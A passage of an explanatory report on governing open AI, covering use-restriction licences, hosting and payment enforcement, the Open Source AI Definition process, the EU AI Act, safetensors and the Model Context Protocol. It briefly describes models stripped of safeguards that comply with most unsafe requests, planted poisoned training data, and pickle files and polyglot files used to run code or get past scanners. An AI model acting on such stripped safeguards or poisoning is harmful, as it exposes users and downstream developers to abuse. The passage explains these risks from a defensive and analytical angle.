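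This mattered because the program was difficult to use, and many people needed help. But it worked only on people who said what they were doing, and one leader said that people making pornography were "not going to tell us". The leaders also didn't always act when they found out. One sometimes learned from crash reports that someone was using the software for pornography, but ignored it because the reports helped to fix bugs.

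The leaders considered adding a filter to block pornographic images, or a watermark to identify the results as fake. They decided against both because anyone could remove the code. They also feared that users would move to a fork without a filter, moderation or ethical guidelines, which would reduce the project's influence.

There was a realistic danger that someone would fork the project to remove a filter. It often had more than 500 users online at once. If just 1% of them were willing and able to remove the filter, that would be at least five people, and only one would need to publish the result. Other users would still have to find the unfiltered version and get it to work. One participant thought a filter would stop many people, because those who want to make abusive pornography mostly aren't interested in how the software works. Nobody tested this, so it is hard to say how many people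 a filter would have stopped.

Openness did help with another kind of harm. Someone had hidden a cryptocurrency-mining program in a closed-source deepfake app, which would have been much harder to do in public code. Widder and colleagues distinguish between harms that come from how software is built, which public code helps people find and fix, and harms that come from how people use it. Publishing a project's code doesn't let anyone see what users do with it on their own computers.

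### How a Responsible AI Licence works

A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, lets people use, change and share a model but lists things they must not do with it. The licence that BigScience (2022) published for BLOOM in May 2022 is one of the best known. The uses it bans include breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

The bans also apply to models derived from BLOOM, for example by fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes BLOOM for customer service and supplies the result to a bank, the company must obey the bans and require the bank to do the same. The bank must then require the same of anyone who uses the model through it. The company can choose other terms for its own version, but those terms must include the original restrictions "at minimum", in the wording of a related licence in ScanCode LicenseDB. This resembles copyleft,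 except that it passes on restrictions as well as permissions.

A model can easily lose its restrictions as people pass it on. If each person has a 90% chance of including them, the chance that they survive five steps is 0.9^5, or about 59%. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it has no practical way to do that on someone else's computer.

Some large companies take the terms seriously. The *BigScience RAIL Guide* from the Korean company SK Telecom tells staff to state the restrictions, apply them to derived models, and consult its open source office before building a service on such a model.

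### More licences, but a smaller share

Two studies by largely the same researchers counted these licences on Hugging Face: *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The shares below are of models that have a licence.

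| Date | Models with a RAIL | Share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The last number is an estimate, calculated as 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models. The 2025 paper also seems to have used a broader definition, so the true fall in share may be a little larger. It describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share. Ordinary open source licences covered 61.5% of licensed models.

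Much of the early growth came from image generators, after Stable Diffusion adopted such a licence in 2022. Some developers have since dropped the restrictions. DeepSeek used them for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, removed them from its Dolma dataset, which allowed it to release models trained on that data under a standard open source licence.

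### Vague terms and no way to check

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell read one of these licences closely in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023). Gaps in its wording made Mitchell wonder whether its drafters meant to act against misuse or mainly to express concern about it.

Some terms are clear but restrict the wrong people. BLOOM's licence bans publishing text from the model without saying that a machine wrote it. Spammers will just leave the label off, but the rule also affects legitimate research. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher pointed out that it affects the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Labelling that text as machine-written would make it look less ordinary.

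McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses that developers can select from a list, and built a website for this. People used it to make 308 licences in about 14 months. Standard wording would help users understand what they are agreeing to, but it wouldn't help anyone detect violations. The 2025 paper finds that tools for detecting them are "severely lacking". A program can search public code for a particular model, but it can't easily determine what somebody is using the model for. The paper also notes that no court had tested the clauses.

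In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, called licences that restrict how software is used "nonfree and unethical", Slashdot reported. According to a summary that wxie (2026) reposted, the Foundation thinks people who want software to reduce social injustice should oppose these licences.

### What comes with the most popular models

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They examined each model's licence, its model card (a page that describes the model) and any use policy (a developer's list of forbidden uses).

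| What the model has | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card | 498 |
| Safety information in the card | 376 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | 307 |
| A use policy | 106 |

The number of cards with safety information is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords including "availability" and any word beginning with "capabilit", which a developer might well use to advertise a model. More popular models did not have noticeably fuller documentation. Documentation varied mostly by developer, with Meta and Google providing more than most.

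The count of use policies leaves out Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that made up 96 of the 500. Alibaba has a use policy but doesn't mention it in the model cards or licences. Including Qwen would raise the total from 106 to 202, or 40% of the sample. Leaving it out seems right, since people who download a model are unlikely to have agreed to a policy they haven't seen.

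Even a visible policy may not bind anyone, because US courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely links to unless users had proper notice of them. A policy may also contradict the licence. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights with no exception for harmful uses, so a separate list of banned uses withdraws rights already granted. Stallman's doubts about copyright are also more serious for models, because copyright normally requires a human author and it is unclear whether a model's weights have one.

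Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models that includes the use policy in the licence itself. That would remove the contradiction between the two, but developers would still have trouble finding out who had broken the terms. They might also have to produce more documentation, because the EU's AI Act exempts many models under free and open source licences from some documentation duties, and a licence with use restrictions may not qualify.

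### Enforcement by hosts and payment companies

In practice, much of the enforcement has come from companies that open projects depend on. Media reports linked the deepfake project that Widder studied to non-consensual pornography. Google then removed the project from search results, GitHub put it behind a login page, and Discord banned some project members. One leader said the project's public statements on ethics were a response to this. GitHub removed the login page only after the project adopted a code of conduct, a change that the licence could not have brought about.

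However, the leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website for technical support and apparently faced no such restrictions.

Hugging Face faced a similar decision in June 2022 over GPT-4chan, a model that Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a toxic message board. Kilcher built it on GPT-J, whose Apache licence did not forbid what he did. Hugging Face at first left GPT-4chan available with warnings and disabled only the tool for trying it online. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised Kilcher's experiment but thought researchers could learn something from the model. After further criticism, the company blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

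Payment companies can put pressure on sites that host models. In May 2025, the card processor for Civitai, a popular site for sharing image-generating models, stopped serving it because it would not remove all sexual material, including legal material. That same week, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. It cited new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. It also told users that the payment companies it was negotiating with required the change. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face.

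Civitai's ban still made the models harder to find, and most people who want a deepfake probably won't search for long. But payment companies are odd enforcers of a community's norms. They answer to banks and regulators, they don't have to give reasons or hear objections, and in this case they also pushed against lawful material. They have little power over a volunteer who shares files for free.

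Hosts also leave up many language models whose safeguards people have removed or weakened. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj counted more than 8,000 repositories of such models. In tests on 20 of them, the models complied with about 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with about 19% for unmodified models. Some of these models have legitimate uses, including safety research, which makes a blanket ban harder to justify.

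### Who obeys a use restriction?

Supporters of use restrictions don't expect every user to obey them. Chae and colleagues argue that a policy can influence what a community expects even when nobody can enforce it in court. People can report violations, and hosts can remove models that are repeatedly misused. A written rule makes this fairer because users know in advance what a host may object to. Developers also ban much the same uses, which suggests that a common standard is possible. BigScience, Meta and Google all forbid harassment, for example.

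Opponents reply that only honest people read the terms, so the restrictions burden only them. If a model had 10,000 users, 100 of whom intended to abuse it, a restriction that deterred 10% of the abusers and put off 2% of everyone else would stop ten abusers and lose 198 legitimate users. That could be worthwhile if each abuser would do serious harm, but might not be if most would only write spam. Nobody has good figures for either percentage.

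The two sides are partly talking about different users. A ban on predicting crime is aimed mainly at police forces and the companies that supply them. These companies have lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect, so the ban may well work on them. Licence restrictions will do very little to stop an anonymous person making pornography of a classmate, or someone trying to build a weapon. These people are often breaking the law already, and they have much less to fear from breaching a licence than from going to prison.

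Restricting use also raises the question of who should write the rules. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers, officials and open source advocates could not agree on whether openness should be conditional. The paper also discusses whose values a definition of "responsible" reflects. Open communities have an advantage here because they are used to settling such questions in public. BLOOM's licence, for example, drew on the participants' ethical charter, whereas most companies write their policies alone.

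Models released under a shared set of restrictions would still have to compete with models that have none. If two models are equally good, a cautious company will usually prefer the one with fewer conditions, and so will anyone planning to do what the conditions forbid. Developers might accept that disadvantage if they were confident that their main rivals would do the same, as in an assurance game. In January 2026 they had little reason to be confident of this, since 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models used Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict use.

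## The Open Source AI Definition

BLOOM's licence forbids some uses, so the model is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's rules for software. A model without such restrictions isn't automatically open source either, because the rules also require source code, and nobody had agreed what that meant for a model. From 2022 to 2024 the Initiative ran a public process to settle the question. Agreeing on the meaning of a term looks like a coordination game, which open communities usually handle well. The Initiative finished on schedule, but many companies still use "open source" in their own way.

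### What is the source code of a model?

The Initiative's definition for software requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". For ordinary software, that is the text programmers write, which a computer translates into a form it can run but people find hard to read. To make a language model, developers write code that collects and filters data, and more code that trains the model on it. Training produces the weights, which nobody wrote or can read the way a programmer reads code.

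The preferred form for modifying a model therefore depends on the change. A developer can improve a model's Welsh by fine-tuning the weights on Welsh text, without seeing the original data. But making a version that was never trained on a particular set of medical records requires the rest of the data, the training code and enough computing power to retrain from scratch.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that training data is not source code, because models acquire their abilities in unpredictable ways and even their creators struggle to repeat a training run. Models do differ from ordinary software in these ways, but that doesn't show that people can do without the data.

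### Four working groups and a deadline

The Open Source Initiative had planned to finish the definition in 2025. Its partners feared that by then the term would have lost any clear meaning, or that EU regulators would have written their own definition, so the board set a deadline of October 2024. The board also wanted support from developers, users and people affected by AI, and examples of existing systems that would qualify.

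The Initiative hired Do Big Good, a firm that specialises in involving the public in design, to run the process. Participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms of free software (to use, study, modify and share) to AI fairly easily, but deciding what people need to exercise those freedoms was much harder.

In early 2024, four working groups, with 32 listed members in total, each studied one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia models, or OpenCV, a library for analysing images. Some members had answered public calls. Do Big Good recruited others from groups that such projects often leave out, including women and people from Africa and Asia. Each working group also included people with inside knowledge of its system. For example, two members of the Llama group worked for Meta. The Llama group also included Mo Zhou, who later proposed a stricter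 rule to Debian.

People on the Open Source Initiative's forum asked why it was studying Llama 2 and BLOOM, whose licences could never qualify as open source. In the discussion below the Initiative's *Report on working group recommendations*, the organisers replied that licences were irrelevant at that stage and that the votes were similar for all four systems under study. They also reminded the critics that "we're on a time-based release schedule".

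### From votes to requirements

Working group members voted on whether each component of an AI system was necessary to use, study, modify or share the system. They initialed their votes in a public spreadsheet. The Open Source Initiative added up the votes from all four groups and compared each component's total with *μ*, the average total per component. The thresholds appear in the Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

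| Votes | Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2*μ* | Required | Training code, model parameters |
| 1.5*μ* to 2*μ* | Likely required | Code that prepares the data |
| *μ* to 1.5*μ* | Maybe required | Training datasets, research paper |
| 0.5*μ* to *μ* | Likely not required | Model card |
| Less than 0.5*μ* | Not required | Sample outputs |

The Open Source Initiative set the cutoff below "likely required", so the March 2024 draft required the code that prepares the data but not the data itself. The organisers pointed to a large drop in votes at that cutoff, but the Initiative later called it arbitrary and said it was meant only to test an idea.

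Comparing each component with the average was a poor way to decide what to require. If every member had voted that every component was necessary, each would have scored *μ* and the Initiative would have required none. Whether a component passes also depends on what else is on the list. A component with 24 votes scores 1.6*μ* if the average is 15, which puts it above the threshold, but only 1.33*μ* if the average is 18, which puts it below. The method can rank components by support, but it can't determine how many of them a user needs.

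The count also had a mistake that nobody noticed until September: only the Llama group could vote −1. The Initiative removed the negative votes and got the same recommendations. It says the votes were only a signal for public discussion, and that some people mistook them for a democratic decision. But version 1.0 kept the same position on training datasets.

In May, volunteers tested 13 systems against the drafts. The Initiative wanted to know whether a definition that didn't require the datasets would admit Pythia, whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. Most volunteers couldn't finish because they couldn't find the documents they needed. Of the systems with results, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass under different licences, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral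 failed.

Testing a definition on clear cases is reasonable, but Pythia was not a clear case for people who thought open source AI needed open data, so classifying it as open source could not settle the argument with them.

The Initiative held a workshop on training data in Paris on 10 and 11 October, with 18 experts from 15 countries. By then it had published a release candidate of the definition. The workshop's white paper was a separate document. The board approved version 1.0 of the definition that month, and the Initiative announced it on 28 October.

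### What version 1.0 requires

Under version 1.0, people must be able to use, study, modify and share an open source AI system for any purpose, without asking permission. The Open Source Initiative requires developers to provide three things:

| Part | What the developer must provide | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data | A licence the Initiative has approved |
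| Parameters | The weights and other settings | Terms the Initiative has approved |
| Data information | Enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system" | Terms the Initiative has approved |

The data information must include a complete description of all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer chose, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available or obtainable from others, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The same requirements apply to anything called "open source weights", so a developer cannot meet the definition by publishing only the weights.

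These rules are more specific than the August 2024 draft. Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) quotes that draft as requiring enough information to recreate the system "using the same or similar data". Version 1.0 dropped that phrase and added the detailed lists.

The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter about training data than the definition itself. It says a developer must share any training data that it can legally share, while version 1.0 requires only a description of the data and the lists of what people can get elsewhere. Suppose a company pays people to write 50,000 example conversations and could lawfully publish them, but prefers not to. The FAQ would require the company to publish the conversations, but a thorough description seems to be enough under the wording of version 1.0.

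### Should developers have to publish the data?

Critics argue that the freedom to study a model is incomplete without its training data. A description of the data may show that 8% of it came from medical websites, but not whether those pages were accurate. It also would not help much in finding a few documents that someone planted to make the model misbehave. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) lists checking for such poisoned data among the benefits of the Initiative's definition, which seems optimistic when part of the data is secret.

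The freedom to modify is incomplete too. People can fine-tune the weights, but they can't remove part of the secret data and retrain on the rest. They would have to train on substitute data, and couldn't be sure that any difference in the result came from the change they intended.

Defenders reply that the law often forbids publishing training data. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their scans without agreeing to have them published. An article on All Things Open points out that EU copyright law lets developers train on some copyrighted works but not redistribute them. Copyright also varies by country, so data that is free to share in one place may not be in another. Almost any large dataset will contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the Initiative thinks a model shouldn't lose its open source status when that material is discovered.

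The medical example is the best argument for version 1.0. With the training code and a good description of the data, a second hospital could build an equivalent system from its own patients' scans. If the definition had required training scans to be released, neither hospital could have called its system open source, however much else it shared.

The argument is weaker for general language models. The Initiative says that requiring open data would limit open source AI to a "tiny" niche, but it also reports that the Allen Institute for AI trains its OLMo models entirely on open datasets, and that EleutherAI has released a large open dataset called the Common Pile. These examples show that developers can build useful language models without secret data, though not that open data is enough to match the best models. The legal obstacles therefore depend partly on how much performance a developer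 is willing to give up.

Other critics think version 1.0 is too strict. They argue that people have made thousands of new versions of Llama without its training code, and that none of the top commercial releases met the definition, according to slides from January 2025 hosted by the OSPO Alliance (2025). The slides also quote a critic on the other side who wants only publicly available training data, but expects a reasonable answer to take "at least a decade".

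Both sides have a point because they have different users in mind. Most people who adapt a model need only the weights, while someone investigating why it behaves as it does may need everything. A definition with a single threshold can meet only one of these needs.

### An election without a full count

The Open Source Initiative published a list of the complaints it had received. Some people thought the process was undemocratic, the choice of volunteers was biased and the result was far from a consensus. Some companies said they hadn't had time to get an official position approved internally. The Initiative accepted that the pace had sometimes hindered consensus and recommended a longer timetable in future.

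The argument continued in the Initiative's board election in early 2025. Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana ran on a joint platform whose main proposal, according to FOSS Force (2025), was to repeal the new definition. After voting closed, the Initiative asked candidates to sign its board agreement before they knew the results. In *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, Kuhn (2025) complained that candidates had only 47 hours to sign, and that the board's chair, Tracy Hinds, had earlier told them they needn't sign unless they won.

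The Initiative excluded Kuhn, Fontana and a third candidate, Bentley Hensel, from the count. The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) explains that two of them had not signed the current agreement and the other had returned it late. Kuhn says that he and Fontana did sign, but Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* explains that both had crossed out parts of the text first. Hinds said that the agreement was five years old and that Kuhn and Fontana had made themselves ineligible by refusing its code of conduct.

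A board can reasonably expect its directors to accept the same rules, but this board had much less reason to leave votes uncounted. The elections were advisory, so it could have published the full result and still declined to appoint anyone who hadn't signed. The 48 ballots from affiliated organisations and 159 from individual supporters were too few to show what the whole open source community thought, but they would have shown how much support the critics had among voters. In Debian, by contrast, supporters of an AI ban know how many people agreed with them.

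Before the election ended, Kuhn had criticised it in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (2025), calling it unfair but not "rigged" and blaming innocent mistakes. That April the Initiative promised to check candidates' eligibility before voting and to give supporters better ways of reaching the board. In early 2026 it cancelled that year's election. Its *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) admits that the elections had diminished trust and calls them "performatively democratic". A working group had until September to recommend another way of choosing directors.

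### A threshold or a scale?

The Initiative treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which supplied the list of components for the working groups, grades models instead. It has three classes, and each includes everything in the class below it.

| | Weights and architecture | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
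| Class III, "open model" | Yes | No | A short description |
| Class II, "open tooling" | Yes | Yes | A short description |
| Class I, "open science" | Yes | Yes | The data itself |
| Open Source AI Definition | Yes | Yes | A detailed description |

The Open Source AI Definition falls between the top two classes. Like Class I, it requires developers to release the code that prepares the data, but it lets them keep some of the data private.

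A scale gives developers credit for each step toward openness. A company that publishes its weights and then adds its training code moves from Class III to Class II, but it still fails the Initiative's test if it won't describe its data. Users also learn more from a scale about what they are getting. But a company in the lowest class can still advertise its model as "open", and many readers won't ask which class it is in.

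Mozilla has moved towards the graded approach. Its foundation endorsed version 1.0 in 2024, but *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) promotes a framework that describes the openness of data, code, weights and documentation separately, and deliberately sets no correct level. Such a framework can coexist with the definition, since a buyer might want both a detailed description and a simple pass-or-fail test. A law that gives open source models special treatment needs the pass-or-fail test.

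### What European law counts as open

The EU's AI Act mostly exempts AI systems released under free and open source licences, unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under its transparency rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models. Their developers must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and provide documentation to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open source licence and publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

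This exemption is easier to get than the Initiative's label. A company that publishes a model's weights under Apache 2.0, with the required information, can qualify without releasing its training code. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) noted that the Act borrows some parts of the older definition of open source software and leaves out or contradicts others. The Initiative had hurried partly to keep regulators from writing their own definition, but the most important regulator had already done so in the Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, almost three months before version 1.0 appeared.

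The exemption from the documentation duties does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about

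6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

operations, just under the limit. With twice as many parameters it would be over, and its developer would have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever its licence. Under the Act's timetable, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them with fines followed a year later.

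The definition could still influence how officials and courts read the Act, and it could matter more for future laws and purchasing rules. In 2026 the Initiative invited all 193 UN member states to a private briefing on the definition, its executive director told members in *UN Open Source Week, AI Fellowship, and 2025 Annual Report* (O'Brien, 2026).

### Who uses the term as defined?

Meta, which had been calling its Llama models open source, rejected the definition when it appeared and said that no single definition existed. A year later Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition, told FOSS Force (2025) that most AI vendors had not accepted the Initiative as an authority. He added that the new definition had failed to stop "openwashing", the practice of calling something open source when it isn't. The Initiative also complained that year that many people still used "open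 source AI" for models with only open weights.

The term "open source" needs more enforcement than most words because it is also praise. Someone who uses an ordinary word in a private sense is normally misunderstood, and so has little reason to do it. But if most developers use "open source" strictly, a company gains by applying it to a model that doesn't qualify, since customers will assume they are getting more than they are. The more companies do this, the less the term is worth to companies whose models do qualify. Agreeing on the label is therefore partly a social dilemma, and the Initiative can penalize misuse only through public criticism.

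Developers show some signs of moving towards the definition. The Open Source Initiative reported in 2025 that the developers of Granite and DeepSeek R1 were releasing more of their training code. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) found that half of the ten most-used open models had licences it had approved. It noted that these models don't necessarily meet the definition, since a developer can use an approved licence without releasing the training code or describing the data. "Open-weight" has also become a common and more accurate name for such models, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss.

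The Initiative has been slow to revise version 1.0. The slides from January 2025 proposed collecting problems with the definition that year and running a revision process in 2026. Instead, in mid-2026, the Initiative began a two-year research fellowship. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* (2026), the fellowship will include workshops that explore "potential updates or revisions". The first Open Source AI Salon, a meeting to discuss the definition's future, took place in Raleigh on 21 October 2026. At the start of December, the Initiative still listed version 1.0 as current.

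### No safety requirement

If governments and companies adopted the definition, a ministry could ask for "open source AI" in a contract and know that it would get the weights, the training code and a full account of the data, but not whether the model was safe. The Open Source Initiative says the definition doesn't enforce responsible development, which it calls "a separate conversation".

The definition can favour less cautious developers. A model that gave real help to someone making a biological weapon could meet every requirement in version 1.0, while BLOOM does not qualify because its licence forbids some harmful uses. A developer that withholds dangerous weights, or gives them only to approved researchers, can't use the label either.

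## Safetensors and the Model Context Protocol

Developers agree much more on two technical standards for AI than on the meaning of "open source". Hugging Face designed safetensors, a file format for model weights, so that opening a model can't run hidden code. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI systems a common way to use outside tools and data. Both spread within a few years, although nobody could force anyone to adopt them. Safetensors protects even people who know nothing about security, while MCP leaves much of the protection to whoever sets up each connection.

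### Model files that could run code

Python programmers often save data with a built-in tool named pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved objects. One instruction can make Python fetch and call almost any function on the computer. This helps with complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker who shares a model add a command that steals passwords or installs malware. The command runs while the file is loading, before the victim has used the model. The attacker can include genuine weights too, so that the model works normally afterwards.

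PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, saved weights with pickle, so many early open models came as pickle files. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that using pickle was an acceptable risk when the field was young, but stopped being one once people routinely downloaded models from strangers.

Hugging Face first released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain text that lists each block of numbers in the model, with its name, shape, number type and position in the file. The numbers themselves follow the header. The file contains no instructions, so the loading program has nothing to execute.

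The loading program can also check the header with simple arithmetic. A block of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers at two bytes each must take up exactly 32,000,000 bytes. If the header gives it any other length, the program rejects the file. It also rejects files with gaps or overlaps between blocks, or with headers large enough to exhaust the computer's memory.

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors code. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, May 2023) presents the results. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the reviewers found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find vague passages in the format's description and missing checks that allowed "polyglot" files, which are valid in two formats at once. An attacker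 could use such a file to get past a scanner that recognises only the harmless format. The developers fixed both problems.

The protection covers only the weights file. Some models also need Python scripts from the same repository, and users still have to trust those scripts. Safetensors will also load the weights of a model that somebody has trained to misbehave.

### Why safetensors spread

The usual explanation is that the safer format was also faster and worked with existing software. The safetensors documentation supports the claim about speed. In its test, the weights of a small GPT-2 model loaded on an ordinary processor in 0.004 seconds, against 0.307 seconds for PyTorch's format, about 77 times faster. That figure overstates the gain, because safetensors can leave the weights on disk until the program needs them. On a graphics processor, loading was only about twice as fast, though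 big models gained more in practice. Hugging Face reported that loading BLOOM onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds instead of ten minutes.

Compatibility also helped. Converting a model doesn't change its weights, and loading software could support both formats, so early adopters gave up very little, unlike networks that switched early to IPv6.

Many developers didn't switch to safetensors even when a tool converted their models for them. Hugging Face's conversion tool makes a safetensors copy of a model and offers it to the model's owner, who only has to accept it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not merged 83.5% of these offers. Some developers complained that converted models didn't load or work properly, but many owners had probably stopped maintaining their models.

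*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories on Hugging Face. It found that 41% were in safetensors and classed the other 59% as unsafe. That probably overstates the danger, since the unsafe group includes formats other than pickle, and a repository with both kinds of file adds to both totals. Still, most files had not been converted to safetensors after two years, even though it was faster and safer.

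Defaults seem to have mattered more. PulseAugur's *Safetensors library audited as secure, set to become default for ML models* reports that after the audit, Hugging Face began installing safetensors with transformers, its widely used library for running models. From late 2023, the library saved new models in that format unless the developer chose another, so people who had never heard of safetensors started producing safetensors files. Because the format was fast and compatible, they had no reason to switch back. The usual explanation therefore accounts well for the lack of resistance, but less well for the change itself, which depended on one company running both the main library and the main website for sharing models.

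The conversion tool was itself vulnerable because it had to open pickle files to convert them. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious file to hijack the service and send altered models to other people's repositories in Hugging Face's name.

In April 2026 Hugging Face moved Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* calls it a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models.

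### One connector for every tool

An AI system that answers questions about a company's sales needs access to the sales database. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that before MCP, each new data source needed its own custom connection. Connecting 10 AI applications to 50 tools could take 500 separate pieces of software. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 60.

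An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a database or sending an email. An AI application connects to the server and retrieves a list of its tools with their descriptions. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result.

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* lists news reports that OpenAI adopted it the following March and Google in April. Adoption was close to a pure coordination game. OpenAI got access to tools that people had already built for Anthropic's models, and those tools reached more users.

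Relying on a rival's protocol is still a risk, since the rival could change it to suit itself. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up within the Linux Foundation. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, joined at the highest membership level, which costs $350,000 according to *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025). The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technology. The Linux Foundation has said that "no single member can steer things unilaterally" (quoted in The Stack).

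OpenAI and Google had adopted MCP months before the transfer, so neutral ownership can't explain why they joined, though it may help keep them there. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project reported 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits at the time of the transfer. By July 2026 the figure was close to half a billion. The number of developers is much lower, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly, but no rival protocol has comparable support.

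### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced a formal proposal process in July 2025, modelled partly on those of the programming languages Python and Rust. Under the project's current Model Context Protocol guidelines, a major change normally goes through these steps:

1. The author takes the idea to the working group for that part of the protocol and wins its agreement.
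2. The author writes the proposal and builds a working prototype. A design on paper isn't enough.
3. The working group sponsors the proposal and names someone to see it through. A proposal without a sponsor goes dormant after 180 days.
4. Reviewers discuss it in public on GitHub, and the sponsor then submits it to the Core Maintainers, who steer the whole project.
5. The Core Maintainers vote over seven days. More than half of all of them must vote in favour, so staying away has the same effect as abstaining.
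6. The author adds the final wording to the specification. If the change affects how software behaves, someone must also write tests that cover each requirement.

There are eight Core Maintainers, so a proposal needs five votes. Two of them, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are also Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove the other six. According to the Model Context Protocol governance rules, only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to those rules, but the changes then need approval from two thirds of the Core Maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's project company.

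In the IETF, rough consensus requires the group to answer every objection. An MCP author must record objections, but five votes can settle the matter even if nobody has answered them. The IETF also lets a losing participant appeal as far as the Internet Architecture Board, whereas MCP's governance rules describe no appeal against a Lead Maintainer's veto, and in this respect MCP resembles the IETF before the revolt of 1992.

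MCP's process does have advantages. The project publishes each tally with a list of who could vote, so readers don't have to guess what "roughly 7/10" means, and recruiting supporters who aren't on the list doesn't change the result. Its strict rules on running code require a prototype before the vote and tests afterwards. A group of eight can also decide quickly.

Model Context Protocol maintainers hold their positions as individuals and keep them if they change jobs. This rule is meant partly to prevent capture by one organisation, according to the proposal that set up the system. It helps, but it doesn't limit how many maintainers one company may employ. The Core Maintainers include Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol at Anthropic, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

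### Security came later, as an option

The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server to check who was calling. This seemed reasonable when people mostly ran servers on their own computers, where the AI application started the server itself, but it became much less reasonable once companies put servers on the internet.

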